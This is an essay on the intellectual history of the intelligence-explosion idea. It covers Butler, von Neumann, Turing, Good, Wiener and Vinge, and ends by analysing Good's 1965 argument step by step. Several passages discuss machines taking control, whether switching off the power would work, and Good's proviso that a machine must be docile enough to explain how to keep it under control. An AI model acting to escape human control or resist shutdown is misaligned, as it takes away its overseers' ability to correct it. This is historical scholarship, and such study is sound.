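# Early warnings of an intelligence explosion, from Turing and Good to Hawking

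## The claims, the people and the earlier writers they drew on

An intelligence explosion is a run of improvement in which capable machines design more capable ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. Much of the later debate about where thinking machines might lead goes back to two sentences by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, British mathematicians who had worked together during the Second World War. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) described what would follow once machines had begun to think: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Good (1965) gave the intelligence explosion its name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so that "there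 would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Turing's sentence is about who ends up in charge, while Good's is about how fast ability grows. Good left open whether people would stay in charge afterwards.

### Three separate claims

Writers on this subject often treat three claims as one: that machines will surpass people, that their improvement will be self-reinforcing, and that people will lose control of them. Each could be true while the other two are false, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

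Suppose first that machines surpass people and nothing else happens. Good (1962) imagined "futuristic oracles" and remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He also wanted a single such oracle, under the control of the United Nations. Put those two thoughts together and people have a machine far cleverer than themselves that answers questions, builds no successor and gives no orders. (Good did not leave it there. He thought people could get round the selfishness by letting the machine improve itself, for instance by growing larger.)

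Computers can also help to design better computers while remaining far less intelligent than people. Engineers have long used one generation of computers to lay out the circuits of the next, and for decades nobody would have called those machines intelligent and anybody could switch them off. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that hardware progress would level off if engineers could not automate the design work.

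People can lose control of a machine that is neither intelligent nor improving itself if it acts faster than they can respond. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave the example of a car that runs head on into a wall before its driver has had time to react.

In this debate, self-improvement means that a machine raises its own ability or builds a better successor, and that the gain feeds into the next round of improvement. Wiener described a checkers program that learned to beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. It learned by adjusting the weight it gave to each of a fixed list of factors. The program met only the first condition, because getting better at checkers did not make it better at writing checkers programs. Takeoff is the transition from machines about as capable as people to machines far more capable. People call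 a takeoff slow if it lasts decades and fast if it lasts weeks or days, and someone who believes in self-improvement can expect either.

### The people

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician whose work in the 1930s laid out what a general-purpose computer could in principle do. During the war he broke German codes at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre. There he met Good (1916–2009), a Cambridge mathematician and strong chess player, born Isidore Jacob Gudak, who was his chief statistician for much of the war. Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that the two men talked at Bletchley about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Both then joined the University of Manchester, he writes, where their former section head, Max Newman, wanted to build a general-purpose computer. Newman was also a regular on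 the panel of the programme for which Turing gave his 1951 talk. Turing's and Good's views were hardly independent, since the two had been thinking about these machines together since the early 1940s. Good went on to research posts in Oxford and, from 1967, to a chair at Virginia Tech.

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1960 article grew out of a lecture he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959.

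Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, though he was better known as a science-fiction novelist. At a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, he gave the word "singularity" its usual meaning in discussions of machine intelligence, a point beyond which technical change is too fast or too strange for people to foresee.

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018), the Cambridge physicist known for his work on black holes, came to the subject late. In 2014 he signed an article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and that December he told the BBC that machines would supersede people. *Mocking AI Panic* points out that Turing had also used the word "superseded" in 1951, as had Samuel Butler in 1872.

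### The main texts, 1863 to 2018

lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous machines, concluded that the ideas grew gradually as they passed from one writer to the next over many decades. The dates bear that out, Good's above all: he was writing about an "explosion" six years before his famous paper.

- 1863: Samuel Butler's letter to The Press, *Darwin Among the Machines*. Machines will become the dominant kind.
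- 1872: Butler, *Erewhon*. The same argument, inside a satirical novel.
- 1948: von Neumann, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. How a machine could build a copy of itself.
- 1949: von Neumann's lectures at the University of Illinois. Above a certain size, construction can become "explosive".
- 1950: Turing, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in the journal *Mind*. Whether machines can think.
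- 1951: Turing's two BBC talks. Thinking machines would outstrip people.
- 1959: Good, "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata". A good enough machine can design a better one.
- 1960: Wiener's article in *Science*. Fast machines can escape correction without being clever.
- 1965: Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, his term for one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
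- 1970: Good, "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers". Switching off the power may not work.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*. Intelligent machines threaten people, who have little choice but to build them.
- 1993: Vinge's paper on the singularity, which makes all three claims at once.
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".
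- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*; Hawking's joint article and BBC interview.
- 2018: Hawking's posthumous book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*.

### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler was a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand when he got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, shortly after his arrival according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*. In June 1863, under the pen name Cellarius, he applied Darwin's theory to machinery. He argued that machines had developed far faster than animals and plants, advancing from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, in almost no time by comparison. Usefulness took the place of natural selection, since people keep and copy the designs that serve them. Butler gave the example of the watch, a small and delicate descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that might one day drive clocks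 to extinction.

Butler argued that people were building their own successors by continually adding to the self-regulating power of machines, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". People would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed and repair them and to produce new machines.

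That last dependence separates him from Good. In 1863 Butler noticed that machines already helped to make machines, but he thought the day when they might reproduce on their own was almost beyond imagining. In his story, human inventors therefore set the pace throughout, and nothing speeds itself up. Machines gradually take over as more people each year spend their lives tending them, without anyone deciding to hand control over. He called for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If readers objected that this was impossible, he replied that their objection proved their servitude had already begun.

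The reply proves too little. If a country cannot give up its pumps and looms, it depends on them, but it is not necessarily ruled by them. People also need wheat without being ruled by it.

Butler later supplied a counter-argument. He enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and reworked it again for *Erewhon*, which appeared at the end of March 1872. The novel's narrator finds a country whose people destroyed their machines after a learned author persuaded them that the machines would supplant them. A rival Erewhonian author answers that machines are not a separate race but limbs kept outside the body, as a spade extends the forearm. It is hard to say how far Butler believed either argument. In the preface to the second edition, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he declined to name. It is therefore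 awkward to treat him as a prophet, since he wrote the machine chapters partly to show how analogies mislead.

Turing and Wiener still drew on Butler. Turing referred to *Erewhon* when he told his listeners to expect machines to take control. Wiener cited Butler twice in 1960. He complained that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could never do anything its makers had not put into it, and he warned that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines grew more capable. The machines Butler knew, Wiener wrote, "involved only power", whereas those of 1960 had some degree of thinking and communication. Both men kept Butler's conclusion but supported it with a new argument, that machines could learn.

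### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann (1903–1957), the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, asked whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long stretches of evolution some have become more complex. Machines seem unable to do the same, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, together with the equipment to read the description and carry it out. The builder would then have to be more complicated than the machine it builds, and each generation would be simpler than the last.

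In his 1948 lecture von Neumann showed a way out. He imagined a reservoir in which machine parts of about a dozen kinds float in large numbers, and put three devices into it:

- A, a constructor. Give it an instruction I that describes any machine, and it collects the parts and builds that machine.
- B, a copier. Give it any instruction, and it makes a duplicate.
- C, a controller. It has A build the machine that I describes, has B copy I, inserts the copy into the new machine and cuts the result loose.

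The constructor, copier and controller together form a machine, D. When D contains I(D), the instruction that describes D, the constructor builds a second D, the copier duplicates I(D), and the controller puts the duplicate inside the second D. This produces a second machine identical to the first, including the instruction.

The instruction I(D) has to describe only D, which is complete before anyone writes I(D). It does not need to contain a description of itself, and of that description, and so on forever, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor follows it as a plan, while the copier duplicates it without reading it. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene.

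The scheme can do more than copy if I(D+F) replaces I(D), where F is any other machine. The parent then builds F as a by-product each time it reproduces. If an accident alters the part of the instruction that describes D, the line will usually die out. But if it alters the part that describes F, the offspring can still reproduce, and they inherit the variation, making a different by-product and passing the change on.

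Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce, "or even construct higher entities". In his 1949 Illinois lectures he called this threshold a "critical size" and guessed that it lay in the millions of parts. Above it, he said, the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine making others more complex and more capable than itself.

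lukeprog judges that this came very close to stating the intelligence explosion. In its wording it did. In substance a good deal was missing, beginning with a definition: von Neumann admitted that his remarks would stay vague until someone had said exactly what complication is. What he had worked out in detail was copying without loss. For growth in complexity he had the possibility of inherited accidents and the example of living things. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reads the Illinois lectures as a search for the threshold at which evolution becomes possible, since crystals already copy themselves and never get anywhere. *From Idea to Reality* stresses a practical motive, that he hoped for machines complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems. On either reading the improving falls to chance and selection, which are slow and mostly produce failures. Good's machine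 improves its successor on purpose, because it is good at design, and nothing in von Neumann's scheme makes a later machine a better designer than an earlier one.

His construction did answer the objection that a machine can never, as a matter of logic, produce something more complicated than itself, though. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had spoken in the discussion after the 1948 lecture, wrote in 1952 that if such a machine could also learn, it could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings than it was.

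## Turing: machines that learn will outstrip us and take control

By 1952, when McCulloch wanted to add learning to von Neumann's self-copying machines, Turing had been thinking about machines that learn for years. He told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that people wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that it might do so by altering its own instructions. In the four printed pages of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he concluded that such machines would outstrip us and take control.

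The exact date of the talk is uncertain. Archivists at King's College, Cambridge, date Turing's typescript to about 1951 and list it as a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester. In *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) identifies the society as a programme that the BBC's Home Service made in its Manchester studio. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, there is no known recording of Turing's voice, so we have to rely on the typescript for what he said. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the Home Service's more popular programmes drew a few million listeners, but there is no figure for Turing's talk.

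Turing's mother, Sara, included the text, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of him, so his prediction was in print six years before Good's paper. Many citations give 1996 as the year of publication because the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the text then.

### A machine that goes to school

Turing questioned the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He first dealt with an objection from mathematics. A theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel implies that any machine built to settle mathematical questions without error will fail on some question that a mathematician could answer. Turing accepted this, but pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes. He thought they could not find entirely new methods without sometimes making mistakes, and that a fallible machine might find new methods too. Newman had doubted that logic could decide the matter at all.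 *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the notes of a seminar that Turing and others held at Manchester in October 1949, records Newman telling the philosopher Michael Polanyi that the case against machines rested on a belief that they could do nothing radically new, and that people should test this belief by experiment.

However elaborate a machine was, people could tell it was a machine if it kept making the same mistake. Turing's machine therefore had to learn, and he described how it might do so.

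The machine Turing described has no hands or feet, communicates by typewriter and spends most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge. Its memory is a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it has said, and every move and card it has played. It also keeps what Turing called "indexes of experiences", which let it find past situations that resemble the present one. One index might list words alphabetically with the times they came up, and another might hold patterns of stones on part of a Go board.

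When the machine has to choose, it looks up the features of its situation, finds what it did in similar cases and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. Suppose it has met a certain corner pattern in Go five times. It defended three times and did well twice, and it attacked twice and did badly both times. It now defends. Often the indexes will favour different choices, so the machine needs a rule for weighing them. Turing thought a crude rule would do at first, such as picking the option with the most votes in its favour.

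A teacher tells the machine what is good and bad with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing had suggested that pleasure would tend to fix the machine's present character, while pain would disrupt it and make settled features vary again. In time the machine would want whatever had regularly gone with pleasure. It would also learn to recognise the teacher's anger as a bad sign, so the teacher would no longer need to "apply the cane".

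Turing wanted the machine's teacher to be a highly competent schoolmaster who knew nothing in detail about how the machine worked. A teacher who did know could choose lessons that assembled a structure he had planned beforehand, which Turing considered almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. A mechanic keeps the machine running and may return it to an earlier state if he suspects a fault, but he may not teach it. This arrangement was meant to show that the machine had really learned, and Turing admitted that nobody would bother with it while still experimenting.

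Late in its education, the machine begins to revise how it makes choices. Its memory now covers parts of its own past states, so "it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been". It develops new kinds of index from regularities in the old ones. It also investigates which rule for weighing conflicting evidence has worked best, and may replace the simple vote with something far more sophisticated. This is a limited kind of self-improvement, because a better rule improves all later choices, including choices about rules. Turing did not say how large the gains would be, or whether each would make the next one easier.

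Turing also wanted every machine to carry a tape of random 0s and 1s, in equal quantities, and to use it in making choices. Its lessons would then not completely determine its behaviour, and an experimenter could influence its development by faking part of the tape. Suppose the experimenter dictates ten choices this way, each between two options, and the machine turns out well. A machine with a fully random tape has a 1 in 2 chance of matching each choice, so its chance of matching all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 1,024 such machines, about one should develop as far as the faked one by luck alone. With twenty dictated choices, it would take about a million machines. Turing warned that his figure was rough, since "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

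### From pupils to masters

Turing then asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible, and to consider the consequences. He expected great opposition, some of it religious and some from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He said the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

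Turing reckoned in 1948 that educating a human being takes twenty years or more, and much of what a person learns is lost when that person dies. A machine that keeps its memory and its indexes never has to start again. Conversation between machines, which Turing also listed as an advantage, helps with a difficulty he did not spell out. A schoolmaster can hardly teach what he does not understand, so a machine with only human teachers might get stuck near their level. Machines that can learn from one another are not limited by what the schoolmaster knows.

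In Turing's account, people build the machines, which become more able through experience, and no machine designs another. His account did not depend on better designs because a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough storage it can imitate any other calculating machine. As he told BBC listeners that May, imitating ever more complicated brains would take larger computers and more complicated programs, but not more complicated computers.

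In his 1950 paper, Turing compared the education of a "child machine" to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped that an intelligent experimenter could make the process faster than evolution, but that experimenter was a person. He came closest to Good's idea in his 1947 lecture, where he predicted that the computer would eventually take over the work of the "masters" who wrote its programs. But he was talking about whose jobs the machine would do, and he did not argue that a machine that programs well would produce a better programmer, which would produce a better one still.

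Turing hardly argued for the step from outstripping people to controlling them. Greater intelligence does not by itself give a machine power, just as a chess champion does not govern the players he beats. Turing perhaps implied one route in his remark about intellectuals. If people struggle to understand what the machines tell them, they may come to take the machines' advice on trust, and control could pass to the machines without a fight. That would fit his reference to Butler, whose machines also take over gradually, but he did not spell it out. He gave the machines no hostile motive, and he did not ask whether a machine trained with pleasure and pain would go on wanting what its schoolmaster wanted.

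### The talk of 15 May 1951

Turing was more cautious about control in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk of about 20 minutes on the Third Programme, the BBC's service for serious music, literature and ideas. It was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers. Jones cites an estimate of 90,000 listeners for a Third Programme broadcast in 1949, and a survey from that year in which 35 per cent of the service's audience counted as working class.

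Turing spent most of the talk defending the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to call digital computers brains. He argued that if a brain is a sort of machine, a universal computer with a suitable program can behave like a brain. He said this depended on being able, in principle, to calculate what the brain will do, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied on the basis of quantum mechanics. The computer would also need enough speed and storage, and Turing thought the storage would have to be at least a hundred times that of the Manchester computer. Nobody knew how to write the program, a task he compared to writing about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island without enough paper.

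Near the end, Turing asked where people would be if machines became more intelligent than them. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Pigs or rats might in theory supersede humanity too, he said, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

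In this talk, people might stay in charge and suffer only a blow to their pride, whereas in the heretical talk they should expect to lose control. The two are compatible, since Turing only supposed that the off switch might work. (Later writers argued at length about whether it could.) Still, the difference between the talks suggests that he was surer that machines would surpass people than that they would rule them.

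The one review that Jones found did not discuss the danger. Martin Armstrong, writing in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused words. He argued that saying a machine thinks defines thought as a mechanical process. Even if he was right about the word, that would not refute Turing's prediction, which concerns what the machines would be able to do.

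### Lovelace's objection and the atomic pile

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If this is true of every computer, Turing's prediction seems doubtful, because it is hard to see how a machine could outstrip people by doing only what they already know how to do.

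The first three speakers in the 1951 series each judged her remark differently. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, agreed with it. He said a computer might modify its own instructions, but it did so "literally and blindly", because a programmer had thought out every modification beforehand. Newman had reservations, pointing out that even programs of moderate length could lead to operations too complex for the programmer to predict.

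Turing accepted the remark as a description of how people used computers at the time, but not as a limit on what computers could do. He agreed that a machine does only what it is ordered to do, but argued that the people giving the orders need not know the consequences, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

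A machine can surprise people without being intelligent, as one of Turing's own examples shows. He had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered one number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Turing's argument does show that a programmer's understanding sets no fixed limit on what a program can do. That was all he needed, because he relied on learning to supply the intelligence. Unpredictability also makes control harder, because people who cannot foresee what their machine will come up with cannot be certain of stopping it in time.

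In the 1950 paper, Turing returned to Lovelace's objection. He suggested that a machine given an idea might respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or it might resemble an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one of them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion were supercritical, so that a single idea might lead them to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

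Turing did not spell out the arithmetic. Let r be the average number of new ideas that each idea prompts. One idea from outside leads to r ideas in the first round, r² in the second, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total, counting the original idea, is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 ideas when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 ideas, and the total grows without limit. A small difference in ability near the threshold of r = 1 therefore makes a very large difference to output.

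This resembles an intelligence explosion, except that r stays constant, so the mind produces more ideas without getting better at producing them. An intelligence explosion would require some of the ideas to raise r or lead to a new machine with a higher r, and Turing did not make that argument. He also did not offer the comparison as proof, and called this part of the paper "recitations tending to produce belief".

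### Jefferson and the sonnet

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, was Turing's most persistent opponent. On 9 June 1949 he gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He said a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He also thought the idea of thinking machines was harmful in itself. Gonçalves (2023) recounts in *Irony with a Point* that Jefferson warned it eroded religious beliefs and lent itself to political dogmas "inimical to man's happiness".

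*The Times* reported the speech and then asked Turing for a reply. He said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He added that the comparison with sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. Three days later the paper printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. Trethowan suggested that if Turing was right, people might have to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had. He raised this danger in public two years before Turing did so on the radio.

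In the 1950 paper, Turing answered Jefferson by applying his standard to people. If nobody can know that a machine thinks without being the machine, then nobody can know that another person thinks either. People instead politely assume that everyone does. Turing proposed to judge a machine as an examiner judges a student, by asking it questions, for instance about its choice of words in a sonnet, and seeing how well it answers. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), the emphasis on language came from Jefferson and Polanyi, and Turing had been content to use chess as a first test until they raised their objections in 1949.

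In January 1952, Turing discussed whether machines can think with Jefferson and Newman in a broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), chaired by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Turing declined to define thought. He said that only the brain's intellectual behaviour mattered, not that it had "the consistency of cold porridge". According to his mother's account in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), he argued vigorously, had some mild support from Newman, and faced most of the objections, especially Jefferson's. Turing told a friend afterwards that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing".

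Whatever its merits as an account of the mind, Jefferson's objection does little to weaken Turing's prediction that machines will take control. Jefferson asked whether a machine could feel, but the prediction requires only that machines learn and reason better than people, which they could do without feeling anything.

### How serious was Turing?

The *British Medical Journal* printed Jefferson's oration with an editorial that mentioned Turing's remark about sonnets and said he had probably not meant it "to be taken too seriously". Later readers have said much the same about his prediction that machines would take control. Copeland calls this closing vision "comic-strip stuff", though he also sees in it a profound grasp of what computers might become. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, with "a serious edge".

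Gonçalves argues that these readings are mistaken and that Turing was writing satire, aimed mainly at intellectuals who thought no machine could do their work. He finds the same argument in Turing's statements every year from 1947 to 1951. In 1947 Turing predicted that the masters of the computer might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". In 1948 he wrote that intellectual people were unwilling to admit a rival because "they have more to lose". In 1950 he made fun of the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible. Gonçalves concludes that Turing genuinely believed in the machines and hoped they would help spread power more evenly in society.

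Turing's repeated claim that machines would surpass people is good evidence that he meant it. One of these passages comes from a technical report for his employer and another from a paper in a philosophical journal, both unlikely places for a running joke. He also declined to offer his radio audience the usual "grain of comfort" that some human characteristic would always be beyond machines. His jokes do not show that he was insincere. Denis Williams, a fellow mathematician at King's, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

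There is less support for Gonçalves's claim about power. Turing wanted machines to threaten the masters' jobs as well as the servants', and he enjoyed telling the masters so. But in the heretical talk, control passes to the machines, and he says nothing about ordinary people getting a share of it. He gives the takeover a single sentence, which relies on a satirical novel. Turing argued at length that machines could learn and gave reasons why they would soon overtake people, so those claims deserve to be taken at face value. His prediction that they would then take control looks more like a guess, though he probably meant it.

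## Good: a machine that designs better machines

Turing expected machines to overtake people by learning, but in his account people built all the machines. Good added the idea of a machine that builds its own successor, which took him some years to develop. When he wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965, he cited three of his own works for it: a book review from 1951, a lecture that IBM printed in 1959 and a chapter from 1962. His reference list includes neither Turing nor von Neumann.

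### From a book review to an "explosion"

In *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, a section of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, Good (1951) discussed a textbook on computers by Douglas Hartree. Hartree had kept an open mind on the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves, by which he meant handling symbols in useful but unpredictable ways. Good replied that if future machines could do this, then machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently. He said they lacked only a suitable program and some random numbers in memory. He added that a machine that was nearly human, or perhaps superhuman, "could become a modern oracle".

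He then guessed that a machine would probably cross the line from inferior to superior if it "could do its own programming". He did not explain why or say what would happen next, so the review describes a threshold but no explosion. The threshold was also vague. Within a few years engineers had compilers, programs that turn a short description of a calculation into detailed machine instructions. They called this "automatic programming", but it did not make computers intellectually superior to people.

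Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in a lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958. Most of the lecture, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would let a machine form its own concepts. Good was only half impressed. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and attracting a grant of $100,000, and noted that Rosenblatt had recently said his latest theorems were wrong.

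On the last page he imagined spending a thousand times as much. Once somebody had designed a machine that was good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could set it to work designing an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he said. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. (He also expected the transition to be very short.)

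Earlier in the same lecture Good had defined learning in a way that bears on this idea, although he did not make the connection. By his definition, an organisation with an aim has a procedure for pursuing it, and learns if it uses experience to change that procedure in ways that tend to improve it. Its way of making those changes is also a procedure, which Good called "type II". He said that this procedure could improve through experience too, as could the procedure for improving it, and so on. The checkers program that Wiener described learned only in the first sense, because its programmer had fixed the rule by which it learned. A program that also found better rules for learning would have reached the second level. Turing's pupil, which revises its way of weighing evidence, had already done something of the kind. Such a machine could become better at improving itself without designing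 new hardware.

### Lizard, baby, baby Newton

In 1959 Good took the first good machine for granted. Three years later, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* described a route to it. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only a million or so were spent in human form. Good concluded that the hard part came early, and that the main problem was perhaps to match the potential of a small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts". If engineers managed that, they could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense. A small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton and better". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

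The argument treats the time evolution took as a measure of how hard each stage is to engineer. This is a weak measure, because evolution was not directed toward producing mathematicians and may have been slow for reasons that don't apply to engineering. By 1965 Good had changed his mind about which stage was hardest. He now thought most of the struggle would lie in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, because the way a baby becomes familiar with the world of objects impressed him more than anything it learns later. Both versions of his argument depend on the last step, from ordinary to exceptional intelligence, being easy.

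In the 1962 chapter, Good foresaw an "explosive development" of science, in which medicine and other pressing subjects "would make giant strides every month" and human scientists would perhaps play only a minor part. In a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The definition is modest enough that a single machine could satisfy it by doing excellent research at a steady pace, without ever improving. The same note cites the 1951 review and the IBM lecture as if all three made the same point, but his claim had changed over eleven years. It began as a threshold, became a handover of all science and technology, and then became a burst of discovery. He did not write of an explosion of intelligence until 1965.

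Good also had doubts in 1962, although he used the word "unquestionably" then too. He thought machines might have a ceiling. They might translate languages and write music and poetry very quickly, but without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. A brain with too many neurons, natural or artificial, might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as firms and countries can grow too big to run. Good wondered whether this was why genius is allied to madness, but he found other explanations more acceptable, including that people often maltreat geniuses in their youth and that a larger head would make a person top-heavy. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred men and women might find a way to remove it.

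An editor of the book added an objection in square brackets at the end of the chapter. Some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress, and human scientists might have an advantage on some of them because they could draw on experiences that can't be translated into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point about intractable problems does not depend on it. If doctors have to follow patients for ten years to learn whether a treatment works, a more intelligent investigator may design a better trial but will still have to wait for the results.

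### The argument of 1965, step by step

Good based his best-known paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper fills pages 31 to 88 of *Advances in Computers, Volume 6*, according to dblp, and discusses the intelligence explosion in one paragraph near the beginning. Barrat calls that paragraph "a simple and elegant proof", and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits it with the basic argument. Good's argument has the following steps.

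1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.
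6. All this holds provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The first step is a definition, so nobody can refute it, but it does not establish that anyone could build such a machine. It also assumes part of the conclusion, that human intelligence would be left far behind. A machine that far surpasses every person would do that before it designed anything, and the explosion could only widen the gap.

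Good states the second step without argument, and for the intellectual part of design it hardly needs one. But producing a better machine also requires making the parts, assembling them and testing the result. Good knew this, since he expected people to reach the right design by "successive approximation", using speculation, theory and experiment. He also thought that without better theory the amount of experiment might be prohibitive. On that view, a cleverer designer would need fewer experiments but would still need some.

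Only the third step has the form of an inference, and it has a gap. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the machine designs machines better than any person does, but not that it can design one better than itself. The machine's history can supply the missing premise. People designed it, and it is a better designer than they were, so it should be able to improve on what they made. This argument is persuasive, but it can fail in two ways.

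The first machine may not have a single designer, since a project on this scale would occupy hundreds or thousands of people. Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, however clever, so a machine could meet the definition by beating each of these people separately and still be no match for all of them together. But if people can build one such machine, they can presumably build a team of them. Good could have answered with his 1962 remark that machines could exchange information far faster than a committee that has to talk, until it became "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

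The other possibility is that the first machine is already close to the best that anyone can make, which would leave little for a better designer to improve. In the paper, Good supposed that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be capable of learning its way to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed machine of 10¹³ components might be equally good. Better design would then reduce the number of components needed by a factor of 10,000. If the first ultraintelligent machine were the careless kind, there would be enormous room for improvement. But Good chose these numbers as an illustration and did not base them on measurements, and even if better design saved that much once, it might not do so again.

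Good asserted the fourth step, the explosion itself, without arguing for it. He wrote that it would "clearly" follow in 1959 and "unquestionably" in later versions. But a series of machines that each design a better one need not lead to an explosion. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 for ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If every later gain is half the one before, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, and no machine reaches 120. If every gain is instead a tenth of the designer's own score, the tenth successor scores about 259 and there is no limit. Good's premises are consistent with both cases. He gave no reason to expect the second, did not say how long each round of design would take, and left out the possible ceiling he had discussed in 1962.

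The fifth step is sounder than it looks, because it does not depend on the explosion. Inventing is an intellectual activity, so the first ultraintelligent machine would by definition be a far better inventor than any person. People could then stop inventing even if the machine never improved. Good wrote only that people need not invent anything more, so they could still invent for pleasure. He gives no argument for the proviso about docility either, though much depends on it.

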